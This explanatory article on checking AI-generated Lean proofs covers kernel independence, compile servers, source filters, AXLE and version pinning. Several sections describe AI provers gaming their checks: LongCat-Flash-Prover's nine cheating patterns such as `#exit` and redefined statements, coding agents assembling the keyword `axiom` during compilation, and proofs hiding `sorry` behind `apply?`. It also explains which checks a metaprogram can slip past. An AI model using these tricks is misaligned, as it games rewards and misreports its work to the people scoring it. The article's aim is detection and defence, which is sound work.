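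### How independent the checkers are

The Arena's 36 entries provide far fewer than 36 independent checks because some programs appear twice. `kefir` and `kefir-wasm` have the same version number, as do `pestka` and `pestka-wasm`, and `metalean-slow` and `metalean-fast`. The official kernel appears as both a stable release and a nightly build.

Others are translations or forks. Carneiro derived Lean4Lean from the official C++ kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Lean4Lean ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code, so it turned out in July to have the Collatz bug as well.

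The Lean Kernel Arena's June page *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda that tests one shortcut. When the fork compares two applications of the same function, it skips comparing the types of any proofs among the arguments, because those types must match if the other arguments do. The rest of the code came from nanoda, presumably with any faults nanoda had at the time.

The checkers `con-ron` (Rust), `con-agua` (assembly language) and `con-leche` (Lean) decline the same nine tests, which may suggest a common origin even though they are written in different languages.

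AI-written checkers raise the same concern. A model that writes a checker after reading the official kernel or nanoda may copy their mistakes, and two checkers from the same model may share new ones. The Arena's table lists each checker's language and version but not who or what wrote it. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* presents a kernel written in Vow, a language its developer intends for AI agents. The kernel is described there as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the same version accepts two of the 97 invalid proofs in the November table.

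The Arena's results allow a rough test of independence. Nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof, and together they make 29 such errors. Spread evenly over 97 tests, that would be 0.3 errors per test. The actual errors are concentrated:

- Six of the nine checkers accept the same forgery, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. They are written in five languages: Rust, C++, Lean, Fortran and Vow.
- Sixteen of the 29 errors fall on five tests whose names refer to nested types, the feature at the centre of the Collatz bug.

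Some of this clustering comes from related programs, since the six include both `metalean` versions and two checkers called `nanoclo`. But part of it probably arises because nested inductive types are hard to implement, and people who work separately make mistakes in the same place. They also rely on the official kernel as a model, because it is the nearest thing to a specification.

Shared ancestry does not determine which kernel will catch a given forgery. The separately written nanoda accepted the #14807 forgery, while Lean4Lean, a close relative of the official kernel, apparently did not. The Collatz file would probably have passed all three kernels in their versions at the time, because Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel and nanoda had a different one. Adding Lean4Lean as a third kernel would therefore have stopped one of the two forgeries that nanoda let through.

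### More kernels or a smaller one

In his postmortem on the Collatz episode, de Moura argued that checking with an independent kernel still worked, because the forgery needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He added that people who rely on this check need current versions of both implementations. Lean FRO took the same view in its notes for Lean 4.32.2 and promised to invest in more testing, hardening and independent kernels.

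This argument's strength is that an attacker's work grows with every kernel a scorer adds. The argument became weaker in August, when a single bug, #14807, got past two kernels. De Moura's position is consistent with this, since the remedy is to add more kernels that differ from each other, but the number of kernels matters less than how differently they are built.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the same episode as a reason to question Lean's design. His late-July post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, begins with the news that both Lean and nanoda had checked a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Paulson did not want to gloat. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he allowed that someone might discover a terrible new one the next day. His criticism is that Lean's kernel does work that need not be done there.

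Nested inductive types are a good example of what he objects to. In Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle, a program outside the kernel constructs inductive types from more basic principles, and the kernel checks each step. If that program mishandles a nested type, the construction fails and the user sees an error. Lean's kernel translates nested types itself, and until August it also accepted the resulting recursor without checking it. A mistake there can lead the kernel to accept a false theorem.

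The evidence from 2026 supports Paulson here. Bugs #14576 and #14616 both came from the kernel's translation of nested types, and the forgeries based on #14806 used a generated recursor. The Arena's errors cluster in the same area. A simpler kernel would also be easier to reimplement, which would help de Moura's plan.

One reply to Paulson is that Lean needs a kernel that does more because it stores its proofs. HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small kernel, normally keeps only the theorem, not its proof. Lean stores the proof term so that someone else can check it later, and a scorer needs that term to run an independent checker such as nanoda. Stored proofs have to stay reasonably short, and a kernel that can calculate, as Lean's does for `decide`, helps with that. Designers of systems such as Rocq also want proof objects to contain programs that run.

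This reply explains why a kernel should compute. It does less to explain why the kernel should translate nested types, since the elaborator already translates recursive definitions into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel.

A smaller kernel would also not have prevented the faults from the overflowing reference count or the old version of GMP, because they were in the software underneath the kernel. Separate implementations protect better against such faults. The precaution in #14808 is a compromise between the two sides, in which Lean's kernel still generates its recursors but now checks them before use.

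## Fast checks for training and bulk scoring

Using a sandbox, a replay and a second kernel is practical for one important theorem, but reinforcement learning and large evaluations produce far more files. The training run in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* sampled four attempts at each of 10,000 problems, so one pass produced 40,000 candidate proofs to check.

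*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of full checking. On one machine with 16 virtual processors, Comparator checked 0.026 submissions a second, so the 40,000 candidates would take about 18 days. Plain compilation handled about 2 proofs a second on a machine half the size. At that rate the job would take five or six hours, although the two measurements used different proofs.

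Developers respond by adding hardware and using lighter checks. According to *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), the Kimina-Prover team reported using 640 processor cores for checking during training, and the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 team reported using thousands for its proof search. The paper's own group had 64 Lean workers on a shared university cluster, so it used a learned model to estimate Lean's verdict on graphics processors. Lean still has to check any candidate that a scorer wants to count, because the model only estimates the result.

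A short time limit also reduces computation. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* allowed 15 seconds per attempt and gave no reward for slower attempts, so a correct proof with a long calculation counted as a failure.

### Compile servers

Lean can check many short proofs in under a second each, but a new Lean process first has to load Mathlib, which takes several seconds. A compile server keeps Lean processes running with Mathlib already in memory. Several AI provers rely on Kimina Lean Server, which *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes as a web service around the Lean REPL. A client sends a batch of complete files, and the server spreads them over a pool of running processes. For each file, the server reports whether it compiled, any error messages, and whether the server detected `sorry`.

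Xin and colleagues compared this server with AXLE, the proof-checking service they built at Axiom Math, and with starting Lean afresh each time. They ran 5,000 competition-style proofs, eight at a time, on a machine with eight virtual processors.

| How Lean runs | Median time per proof | 90th percentile | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New process for every proof | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |
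| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE, compilation only | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |

All three gave the same verdict on every proof: 4,708 passed, 287 failed and 5 ran out of time.

Xin and colleagues warn that reusing a process can let changes left by one submission affect the next, and can let a crash spread to other requests. AXLE runs each request in its own sandboxed process, without network access or permission to write files. This adds 0.3 seconds to the median time but lowers throughput by only 2 percent.

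A compile server has no copy of the assigned theorem to compare a submission with and no list of approved axioms. Its "success" result is about as reliable as the blue ticks in an editor, so developers add filters.

### Filters on the source text

The filter that takes the least compute is a list of banned words. On the Lean forum in February 2026, Austin Hatfield described a benchmark of 297 problems that bans 19 words, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`. It also treats warnings as errors and prints each theorem's axioms. The mathematician Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs.

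Word lists reject some honest submissions. By default, one checking tool on Reservoir rejects files that contain phrases such as `local instance` or `local notation`, which are ordinary Lean features that a correct proof may use. The tool therefore lets the scorer exempt particular phrases.

Word lists also miss forgeries. Xin and colleagues report a case from FormalQualBench, a benchmark by the company Math Inc., in which the AI coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that compiled but reached the goal through a workaround in elaboration. One submission, for a theorem about spaces of continuous functions, joined two fragments of text to make the keyword `axiom` while Lean was compiling the file, then used the new axiom to prove the goal. The whole word never appeared in the source, so a text search could not find it, but an axiom audit detects the new axiom. AXLE rejects this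 pattern, and Comparator's list of permitted axioms rules it out too.

Some forgeries contain no suspicious words. In another example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own `sqrt`, which returns its input unchanged, and then appears to prove that the square root of 4 is 4.

A syntax-tree check parses the problem and the answer into trees of commands and expressions and compares them part by part. It is more precise than a word list because it does not confuse a command that installs an instance with a comment that contains the word "instance". For the odd-number theorem, it would require the original import and theorem statement, allow additional lemmas, and reject a new instance of addition. The check still works on text, so it does not compute what the symbols in a statement refer to.

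### Nine cheating patterns in LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) shows what can happen when a prover trains against weak filters. A team at the Chinese company Meituan trained the 560-billion-parameter model to state and prove theorems in Lean. At first, the team rewarded a proof if the file compiled and the target theorem matched the problem. The prover could edit everything else in the file.

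Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of training attempts that passed rose sharply. The team found that the model was exploiting its freedom to edit the rest of the file. They sorted the tricks into nine patterns, which the table arranges in three groups. The team did not test the entries in the last column, which are inferred from how the checks work.

| Group | What the submission does | Check on the compiled file that should catch it |
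|---|---|---|
| Changes the statement | Replaces the theorem with a trivial one of the same name | Comparison of statements |
| | Adds a hypothesis, possibly a contradictory one, through the `variable` command | Comparison of statements |
| | Redefines a concept that the statement uses | Comparison of statements |
| | Installs an instance under which, for example, every number divides every other | Comparison of statements |
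| | Alters a definition supplied with the problem | Comparison of definitions |
| Assumes the result | Declares an axiom or an opaque constant and argues from it | Axiom audit |
| | Uses `unsafe` or `partial` definitions to reason in a circle | Ban on unsafe definitions, and a check that the theorem is still a theorem |
| Interferes with Lean | Stops compilation with `#exit` before Lean reaches the theorem | Lookup of the named theorem |
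| | Adds syntax or metaprograms that change how Lean processes the file | Comparison of statements, and replay outside the session |

The `#exit` trick can defeat two reasonable checks at once. Lean stops before it reaches the theorem, so it reports no error, and a text comparison can still find the theorem, word for word, in the part that Lean skipped.

The team detected all nine patterns with one tool, a small parser of its own that turns Lean code into syntax trees and compares the problem's tree with the proof's. The team put this check into the reward and resumed training from step 80. It then tested the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems, applying the checks one after another:

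| Check, added to those above it | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax trees are consistent | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, the syntax-tree check rejected 713 of the 999 proofs that had passed the other two checks, or 71 percent. The repaired reward produced more proofs that passed all three, 499 against 286, so the loophole had hindered the model's real progress as well as inflating its pass rate. The paper gives no rates for the individual patterns.

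Even after the repair, 203 of the 702 remaining proofs failed the syntax-tree check. Some may have been legitimate, since a correct proof can define its own notation or use a `partial` function in a custom tactic. The paper does not compare these results with a kernel replay, so it does not show how many of the rejected proofs were invalid.

The filter can also be too lenient for some scorers, because its nine patterns do not include `native_decide`. An example proof plan in the paper uses that tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24, and a standard axiom audit would reject the finished proof.

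### What AXLE checks and what it skips

AXLE's `verify_proof` tool examines the declarations that Lean has elaborated, not only the text. It compares statements with the scorer's version, audits the axioms, and rejects any declaration that contains `sorry` or is marked `unsafe`. Axiom Math also bans `open private`, which gives a file access to another module's private declarations. By default the service ignores the submission's imports and uses a header it has already loaded, which is faster.

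The tool does not replay the proof. It assumes that every declaration in the environment went through the ordinary kernel check, so it accepts a metaprogram that inserts an unchecked theorem directly, as Limperg's did in 2023. Xin and colleagues include such a forgery, taken from lean4checker's test suite, and confirm that `verify_proof` accepts it. They describe leaving out replay as a deliberate choice for speed, intended for cooperative clients. Axiom Math does not expect to change this and recommends stricter tools for untrusted code.

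Xin and colleagues measured what the omission saves by running three checkers on 1,000 randomly chosen requests from AXLE's production traffic, four requests at a time. They left out lean4checker because it does not compare a proof with a given statement.

| Checker | Median time | Mean time | Submissions per second | Verdict within 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 9.2 s | 0.43 | 100% |
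| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37.3 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 151 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

The means are the published total times divided by 1,000. They agree with the published throughput if those totals add up the times of requests that ran in parallel. Comparator is 99 times slower than AXLE at the median but only about 16 times slower in throughput, which is the relevant figure for someone paying for machines. The gap is smaller in throughput because a few slow proofs take up most of AXLE's time too.

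Comparator timed out on 62 of the 1,000 requests and agreed with `verify_proof` on the other 938. SafeVerify disagreed with them on 7 of the 999 requests it finished, each time rejecting a proof that both accepted. Lean includes the module name in a private lemma's internal name, so the same lemma had different names in the scorer's file and the submission. SafeVerify therefore reported the lemma as missing, although the theorem itself matched.

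Xin and colleagues conclude that the missing replay rarely matters for typical AI-generated proofs, and report no natural request that passed `verify_proof` but failed a stricter checker. The sample is less reassuring than its size suggests, because 880 of the 938 agreements were rejections. Only 58 requests were proofs that both tools accepted, and only accepted proofs can reveal a false acceptance. If a fraction f of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts were forgeries, the chance of seeing none in 58 would be

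(1 − f)⁵⁸.

This is about 5 percent when f is 5 percent. The data therefore cannot rule out a forgery rate of a few percent among accepted proofs, although they give no sign of one.

### Rewards for unknown holes

Production traffic is also weak evidence of how a checker will hold up when a prover trains against it, because training reinforces any trick the checker accepts. In the forum thread about a more robust training pipeline, GasStationManager, who expected proof checkers to contain occasional bugs, pointed out that developers receive no notice when a model finds one. They see a rising pass rate whether the model has found a new exploit or really improved. LongCat's team noticed because the surge was so abrupt, but might have mistaken a trick that worked on only a few problems in a hundred for learning.

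Rute questioned whether there would always be bugs to find. He thought a small, heavily inspected checker would leave little to attack, apart from a true kernel bug or something equally ingenious. The kernel bugs of 2026 weaken his argument. However, people and AI agents found them by deliberate search, and there is no report of a prover finding one by chance in training.

The disagreement over AXLE is about whether a prover in training would ever try what `verify_proof` does not check. `apply?` is an ordinary tactic, so DeepSeek's model could reach it by writing ordinary proofs. Inserting an unchecked theorem takes a metaprogram, which few proofs contain. But LongCat's patterns include metaprogramming, and the FormalQualBench submission used it to build an axiom, so inserting an unchecked theorem is within reach of current systems. A developer who trains with `verify_proof` could add a syntax-tree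 filter that rejects submissions containing metaprograms. The filter would take little time to run and would block the obvious route to an unchecked theorem, but it would also reject legitimate proofs that define their own tactics.

GasStationManager also proposed planting canaries, statements known to be false, among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker is faulty. A variant includes both a theorem and its negation and looks for cases where the prover "proves" both. Canaries can expose a kernel bug that every available checker shares, which comparing two checkers cannot do.

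Canaries also have weaknesses. Rute expected that a language model might not try to prove a blatantly false statement, so the canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that developers who discarded every model caught by a canary might end up selecting models that cheat but avoid canaries.

#### An audit of proofs found by search

Search can exploit a weak check even without further training. Bodla and Yang used Kimina Lean Server to guide a tree search with three frozen prover models. The search scored each proposed step by adding a critic model's rating to the share of proof attempts that compiled and contained no visible `sorry`, and it made more attempts on high-scoring branches. A proof that compiled with a hidden gap therefore raised its branch's score.

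With DeepSeek's 7B model and 128 attempts per problem, the axiom audit rejected 19 of the 44 PutnamBench solutions that the search found. One rejected proof was meant to show that two successive power towers of 2 leave the same remainder when divided by n. It had a base case and what looked like an induction, but the induction step ended in a series of fallback tactics, the last of which was `apply?`. The server accepted the proof, but the axiom printout listed `sorryAx`.

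The other two models had no such proofs, and DeepSeek's model had them on only one of the four benchmarks, PutnamBench. On a set of 200 graduate-level physics problems, DeepSeek's model produced the suspicious pattern for one problem, and none of those attempts compiled. Bodla and Yang suggest that the model knew too little of the physics library to build the surrounding proof. The light check was therefore adequate for two models and badly misleading for the third, so developers cannot rely on a clean result from someone else's model to show that the check is adequate for their own.

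### A full check for everything reported

In the 2025 thread, Rute proposed using fast checks in training loops and user tools, and rigorous checks on every final result, including claimed benchmark scores. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) follows a similar rule. Its search checks incomplete proofs with Kimina Lean Server, but a task counts as solved only after a fresh verification of the finished file.

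Bodla and Yang's larger experiment shows how much time this saves. It had 659 problems and 128 attempts at each, or 84,352 candidates. Suppose that each takes as long to check as the average request in AXLE's sample, on the same kind of machine:

| Plan | Time on one machine |
|---|---|
| Comparator on every candidate | 37 days |
| SafeVerify on every candidate | 9 days |
| `verify_proof` on every candidate | 2 days and 6 hours |
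| Comparator on one proof for each of 44 claimed solutions | 28 minutes |

The last two rows make up the two-stage design, in which the full check adds less than 1 percent to the cost. This changes little for larger proofs. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) reports 155 seconds for a Comparator check of a project with 22 files and 7,384 lines of Lean.

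If Comparator rejects the proof chosen for a problem, the harness should try the other accepted proofs before it marks the problem unsolved, since one of them may be sound. It should also rerun timeouts with a longer limit.

This design protects the published score but not the model, because training has already rewarded the forgeries by the time anyone runs the full check. Running the full check on every accepted candidate during training would solve that, but the added checking time depends on how often candidates are accepted. In AXLE's sample, about 6 percent of requests passed, and running Comparator on those alone would roughly double the total checking time. LongCat's prover passed the light checks on about 70 percent of problems even after the repair, so the full check would have had to run on most of its output.

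A random sample of accepted proofs costs much less. If a fraction f of them are forgeries that the full check can detect, a sample of n contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At step 100 of LongCat's training, the syntax-tree check rejected 71 percent of otherwise accepted proofs (f = 0.71). If all of those rejections were justified, checking three random accepted proofs would have had a 98 percent chance of exposing the problem. For a 95 percent chance of catching an exploit that appears in 1 percent of accepted proofs, a developer needs to check about 300 of them, which takes a little over three hours on one machine at Comparator's average speed.

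The sample has to go to a checker that covers what the light check omits. For `verify_proof`, that checker has to replay the proof. For a compile server, it also has to compare statements and audit axioms. If the checker finds a forgery in the sample, the developer can repair the reward and resume training from an earlier saved version of the model, as LongCat's team did from step 80.

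## Pinning Lean and Mathlib versions

When a scorer finds a forgery, every proof that the same software accepted comes into doubt. To recheck those proofs, the scorer has to know which versions accepted them. A version pin is an entry in a project's files that fixes the exact version of one component. For the odd-number theorem, the file `lean-toolchain` pins Lean:

```text
leanprover/lean4:v4.34.0
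```

An entry in `lakefile.toml` pins Mathlib:

```toml
[[require]]
name = "mathlib"
scope = "leanprover-community"
rev = "v4.34.0"
```

Here `v4.34.0` is a tag, a label that a maintainer could move to different code, whereas a commit identifier always refers to the same code. Lake, Lean's build tool, looks up the tag and writes the exact commit of Mathlib, and of every library Mathlib uses, to a third file, `lake-manifest.json`.

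The Lean and Mathlib pins have to match. In an October 2025 forum discussion, one participant warned that using a different Lean version from Mathlib's will almost always produce errors, and TyDHC suggested setting the version in both files. Hungerford (2025), in *Should mathlib be buildable with leanprover/lean4:v4.22.0?*, reported a failed build after installing Lean 4.22.0 and requiring Mathlib without a `rev` line. Lake had probably fetched the newest Mathlib, which needed a newer Lean.

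These files do not pin a checker that the scorer installs separately, such as nanoda. The Lean release number also does not fully determine the kernel. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, someone who compiles Lean from source can replace the arithmetic library GMP with Lean's own code, or force the build to accept an old GMP. Scorers should use the official binaries or publish their build settings.

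### What changes between versions

Lean had 12 releases in 2025 (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*). That June, Kevin Buzzard told a user with a pinned project that the developers backported nothing to older releases and promised no backwards compatibility. His own project, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, updates to the current Lean and Mathlib about once a week.

Tactics can stop working after an upgrade. Since Lean 4.33.0, the elaborator has unfolded fewer definitions when it checks whether types match, so `simp` or `grind` may no longer apply a lemma that an old proof needs. The Lean Language Reference calls this the change most likely to need attention when porting, and names an option that restores the old behaviour. The option affects elaboration, so allowing it does not weaken the kernel check. The same release can also help a proof, because it let `decide` evaluate `Fin.foldl`,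 a standard loop function on which it used to get stuck.

Lemma names also change between versions. Lean 4.34.0 renamed `Nat.div_eq` to `Nat.div_eq_ite` to free the old name for a different lemma. Proofs that use the old name still compile for now because Lean keeps it as an alias, but they produce a deprecation warning. A harness that treats every warning as a failure will reject them.

A revised definition can change whether a statement is provable. Before version 4.33.0, Lean's floating-point numbers had no logical content, so nobody could prove from the definitions that 0.1 + 0.2 differs from 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. Version 4.33.0 gave them a logical model, and `rfl` now proves the statement by having the kernel compute the answer.

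#### The perfect set in ProofNet

A benchmark's maintainers can also rewrite a statement when the library improves. One exercise in ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level mathematics, is to prove that every closed set in a separable metric space is the union of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points) and a countable set. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet came out, so ProofNet's developers required the set to be closed and equal to its set of cluster points. The later edition, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's definition, `Perfect`.

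Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider the two versions interchangeable on paper. In Lean, though, a solver has to prove them equivalent before switching between them, and `Perfect` has many more ready-made lemmas.

The difference may be larger than the audit suggests. In Mathlib, x is a cluster point (`ClusterPt`) of a set P if every neighbourhood of x contains a point of P, possibly x itself. Every closed set therefore equals its set of cluster points, even {0} on the real line, whose only point is isolated. If the original statement uses `ClusterPt`, a solver can take the given closed set as the "perfect" one and the empty set as the countable one, which makes the theorem almost trivial. `Perfect` rules this out because it requires other points of the set arbitrarily close to each point. A solution to the first edition would then be weak evidence that a prover could solve the second.

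#### The many versions of miniF2F

MiniF2F began in Lean 3 and other proof languages, and several groups ported or corrected it separately. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on seven variants:

| Variant | Problems | Certified defects | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 port by Kaiyu Yang, early version | 488 | 13 | 5 |
| Lean 4 port by Kaiyu Yang, later version | 488 | 6 | 0 |
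| v2c | 488 | 8 | 3 |
| v2s | 488 | 8 | 3 |
| Harmonic | 485 | 0 | 0 |
| justincasher | 485 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimina-Prover's version (AI-MO) | 244 | 1 | 0 |

If the five counterexamples in the early port concern different problems, no honest prover can score above 483 out of 488, or 99.0 percent. The same prover could gain a percentage point on the later port without improving. The Kimina-Prover version has 244 problems, half the usual number, so its percentages come from a different test.

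The Harmonic and justincasher variants have identical counts in every category the audit lists, so they may be the same problems under two names. Many papers specify only "miniF2F", so readers cannot work out how the variants they used are related. The audit recommends that every dataset state its intended Lean and Mathlib versions.

### Old pins keep old holes

A benchmark can avoid drift by never upgrading Lean or Mathlib. Every prover then has the same statements, tactics and lemmas, so last year's scores are comparable with today's.

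Pinning a Lean version leaves every kernel bug found after its release unfixed. VulnCheck's security advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* covers the bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture and lists every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 as affected. That includes the 4.9.0 that DeepSeek used and the 4.15.0 on which Bodla and Yang ran PutnamBench. The fixes came out only in new releases, and Lean's notes for 4.33.1 encourage everyone on 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade.

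A known hole is also easier to exploit than an unknown one. Release notes explain what the kernel failed to check, and anyone can download the invalid test proofs from the Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* page. These proofs are meant for people who write checkers, but a submitter could study them too, and a language model may have seen them in training.

The table lists the releases that matter most to a scorer.

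| Lean release | Date | What it changed for checking |
|---|---|---|
| 4.20.0 | By June 2025 | Lean reports the last known variant of the `apply?` failure |
| 4.29.0 | Release candidate on 17 February 2026 | Each `native_decide` computation adds its own axiom, so lists of forbidden names need updating |
| 4.32.1 | 22 July 2026 | The kernel rejects free variables in `opaque` values, a gap that did not affect Comparator |
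| 4.32.2 | 28 July 2026 | The kernel checks the arguments that the Collatz forgery exploited, which Comparator had let through |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August 2026 | Three more soundness fixes, one affecting Comparator, and a recursion limit that no longer depends on the machine |
| 4.33.1 | 21 August 2026 | Fixes for three bugs that OpenAI reported, one of which also fooled nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | 14 September 2026 | The same fixes, a repair of the string-slicing bug that affected `native_decide`, and a new location for the replay function |
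| 4.35.0 | Current by 28 November 2026 | Its kernel gives the expected answer on all 247 scored tests in the Lean Kernel Arena |

An upgrade can break the checkers as well as the proofs. Lean 4.34.0 renamed the replay function and changed its return type, so tools that call it need changes. The same release redefined the Boolean operation "and". Comparator requires every definition behind a statement to match, so it would report a difference if a scorer compiled the challenge on 4.33.1 and the solution on 4.34.0. Scorers therefore have to upgrade both together.

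### Updating the checker without changing the problems

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because the statement and the checker do not need the same pin. The Mathlib commit has to stay fixed for the problem to keep its meaning, but a newer kernel can check the finished proof. For a proof accepted on Lean 4.15.0, the procedure would be:

1. Rebuild the challenge and the solution with their original Lean and Mathlib versions, in a sandbox.
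2. Export both with a copy of lean4export built for Lean 4.15.0.
3. Compare the statements and audit the axioms in the exported text.
4. Give the exported solution to the current official kernel and a current version of nanoda.

The exported file contains the old definitions, so the verdict still applies to the original problem. No tactics run after the first step, so later changes to `simp` don't matter. The Lean Kernel Arena does something similar with its *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a forged proof whose file is labelled Lean 4.29.1 and lean4export 3.1.0. The 4.35.0 kernel reads the file and correctly rejects it.

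The exporter used in this method must match the project's Lean version, so a scorer with an old pin may have to adapt the current exporter to that version before today's checkers can read the result. Lean Kernel Arena notes that Lean4Lean compares some basic definitions with those it expects, which makes it sensitive to the Lean version it was built against. It could therefore reject an honest proof from an older version.

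Another option is to adapt the checking program to the old release. *SafeVerify* has separate branches for four published sets of proofs:

| Proofs | Lean version of the branch |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 4.9.0 |
| Seed-Prover, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 4.14.0 |
| Kimina-Prover, miniF2F | 4.15.0 |
| Trinity, a bound related to the ABC conjecture | 4.20.0 |

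With these branches, scorers don't have to port proofs, but the replay uses the old release's kernel, which has known bugs. Scorers should also confirm that a branch includes the January 2026 fix for Hanson's forgery.

Hosted services may run a different Lean version from the one a client requests. Axiom Math offers Lean FRO's Comparator through its web service, which supported only Lean 4.21.0 according to the February 2026 documentation. Clients had to name an environment, but the service ignored the value, and one example in the documentation requested Lean 4.26.0. A scorer who copied that request into a published record would have named the wrong kernel, and the kernel that ran was old enough to have the Collatz bug. The record should contain the version that the checker reports.

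### Re-scoring after an upgrade

Most benchmarks eventually have to move to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, if only because new provers learn current Mathlib. The scorer can then rebuild the accepted proofs on the new version. Suppose a prover had 200 accepted proofs, and after the rebuild 185 still pass, 14 no longer compile, and the kernel rejects 1.

The 14 proofs may still be valid, because a renamed lemma or a changed tactic can stop compilation. The scorer can export them on the old version and check them with the new kernel. If all 14 pass, the prover's corrected score on the old version is 199. On the new version, its score is 185 plus the number of those proofs that someone repairs. The one rejection needs investigation, since the cause may be a forgery or a new limit, such as the kernel's 128 MB cap on numerals.

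Rebuilding old solutions can only lower a prover's score, because it doesn't count problems that the prover failed before but could solve with the new tactics. A fair comparison with a newer prover requires either rerunning the old prover on the upgraded benchmark or comparing both on the old version.

A benchmark should also number the revisions of each statement, so that "`sum_first_n_odds`, revision 2" always means the same theorem. Comparing source text can miss a revision, because Mathlib can change a definition that the text uses. Comparing the exported statement and all its definitions finds every change, but most will be harmless, like the new definition of Boolean "and". A practical rule is to use two numbers, raising the first when a reviewer decides that the meaning or difficulty has changed and the second when only the explicit form has changed.

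If the two versions can coexist in one Lean file, a proof that they are equivalent shows that they mean the same thing. One may still be easier to prove than the other, as the lemmas that come with `Perfect` show.

The Lean Kernel Arena plans to handle its own drift by working in rounds. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*, the site will archive each closed round unchanged, with the raw results and the test suite, and results are only really comparable within a round. It had closed no rounds by late November 2026. Benchmarks could run their leaderboards in rounds too.

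### A record for one accepted proof

The table shows what a scorer could publish with a single solution to the odd-number problem. The benchmark, OddSums, and the results are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | OddSums 2.0, test half, `sum_first_n_odds`, revision 2.1 |
| Challenge | `Challenge.lean`, with a cryptographic hash of the file |
| Submission | All source files, their hashes, the name of the prover and the date |
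| Lean | 4.34.0, official Linux release, with the full output of `lean --version` |
| Mathlib | The full commit identifier behind the tag `v4.34.0` |
| Build files | `lean-toolchain`, `lakefile.toml` and `lake-manifest.json` |
| Exported proof | The text file, its hash and the version of lean4export |
| Comparator | Its version and complete configuration file |
| Kernels | Official kernel 4.34.0; nanoda commit `0da9f98`, thread stack raised to 256 MiB |
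| Axioms | Permitted: the three standard ones. Found: `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` |
| Sandbox and limits | Sandbox program and version, Linux version, no network, 16 GB of memory, 600 seconds |
| Result | Statement matches, axioms permitted, both kernels accept, with the complete output of each tool |
| Later checks | 28 November 2026: official kernel 4.35.0 accepts the exported proof |

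The nanoda entry includes the stack size because the commit alone does not describe the program that ran. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site raises each thread's stack size from 16 to 256 MiB, since some tests need deeper recursion. An unmodified copy of the same commit could fail on a valid proof. The Arena also reports every nanoda failure as a rejection, whatever the cause, which is a good reason to keep the original output.

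SafeVerify's saved report is a useful model for recording the result itself, because it also lists each declaration's kind and axioms in both the scorer's file and the submission.

The exported proof takes the most space because it includes every declaration the theorem depends on. The scorer could store it separately and publish only its hash with the score. The export is worth keeping even if the source files are public, because a later reader can check it with a new kernel without rebuilding an old version of Mathlib.

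## The same checks in Rocq, Isabelle and Dafny

Most AI provers target Lean, but general-purpose models now write proofs in other systems too. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 prove 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Rocq, formerly called Coq. They argue that such models, unlike provers trained on Lean code, have no strong bias towards one proof language. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), researchers connected a coding agent to Isabelle and had it formalize paper proofs about programming languages. Scorers in these systems also have to find missing proofs, added assumptions and changed statements, but they use different tools to do it.

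### Rocq

Like Lean, Rocq separates its tactics from a small kernel that checks their output, according to the Coq 8.15 reference manual. An unfinished version of the odd-number theorem looks like this:

```coq
Fixpoint sum_odds (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => 0
  | S k => sum_odds k + (2 * k + 1)
  end.
```

Theorem sum_odds_eq : forall n, sum_odds n = n * n.
Admitted.
```

The command `Admitted` accepts the theorem without a proof and turns it into an axiom. Rocq's axiom audit is the command `Print Assumptions`, which follows citations as Lean's does. For any theorem that uses `sum_odds_eq`, it prints:

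```text
Axioms:
sum_odds_eq : forall n : nat, sum_odds n = n * n
```

Lean lists every gap as `sorryAx`, while Rocq lists each one under its own name. Rocq's printout therefore shows which planned lemmas a proof relied on, as Rute wanted for Lean. But this also means a scorer needs the approved list even to catch unfinished proofs. If a theorem depends on no assumptions, Rocq prints "Closed under the global context".

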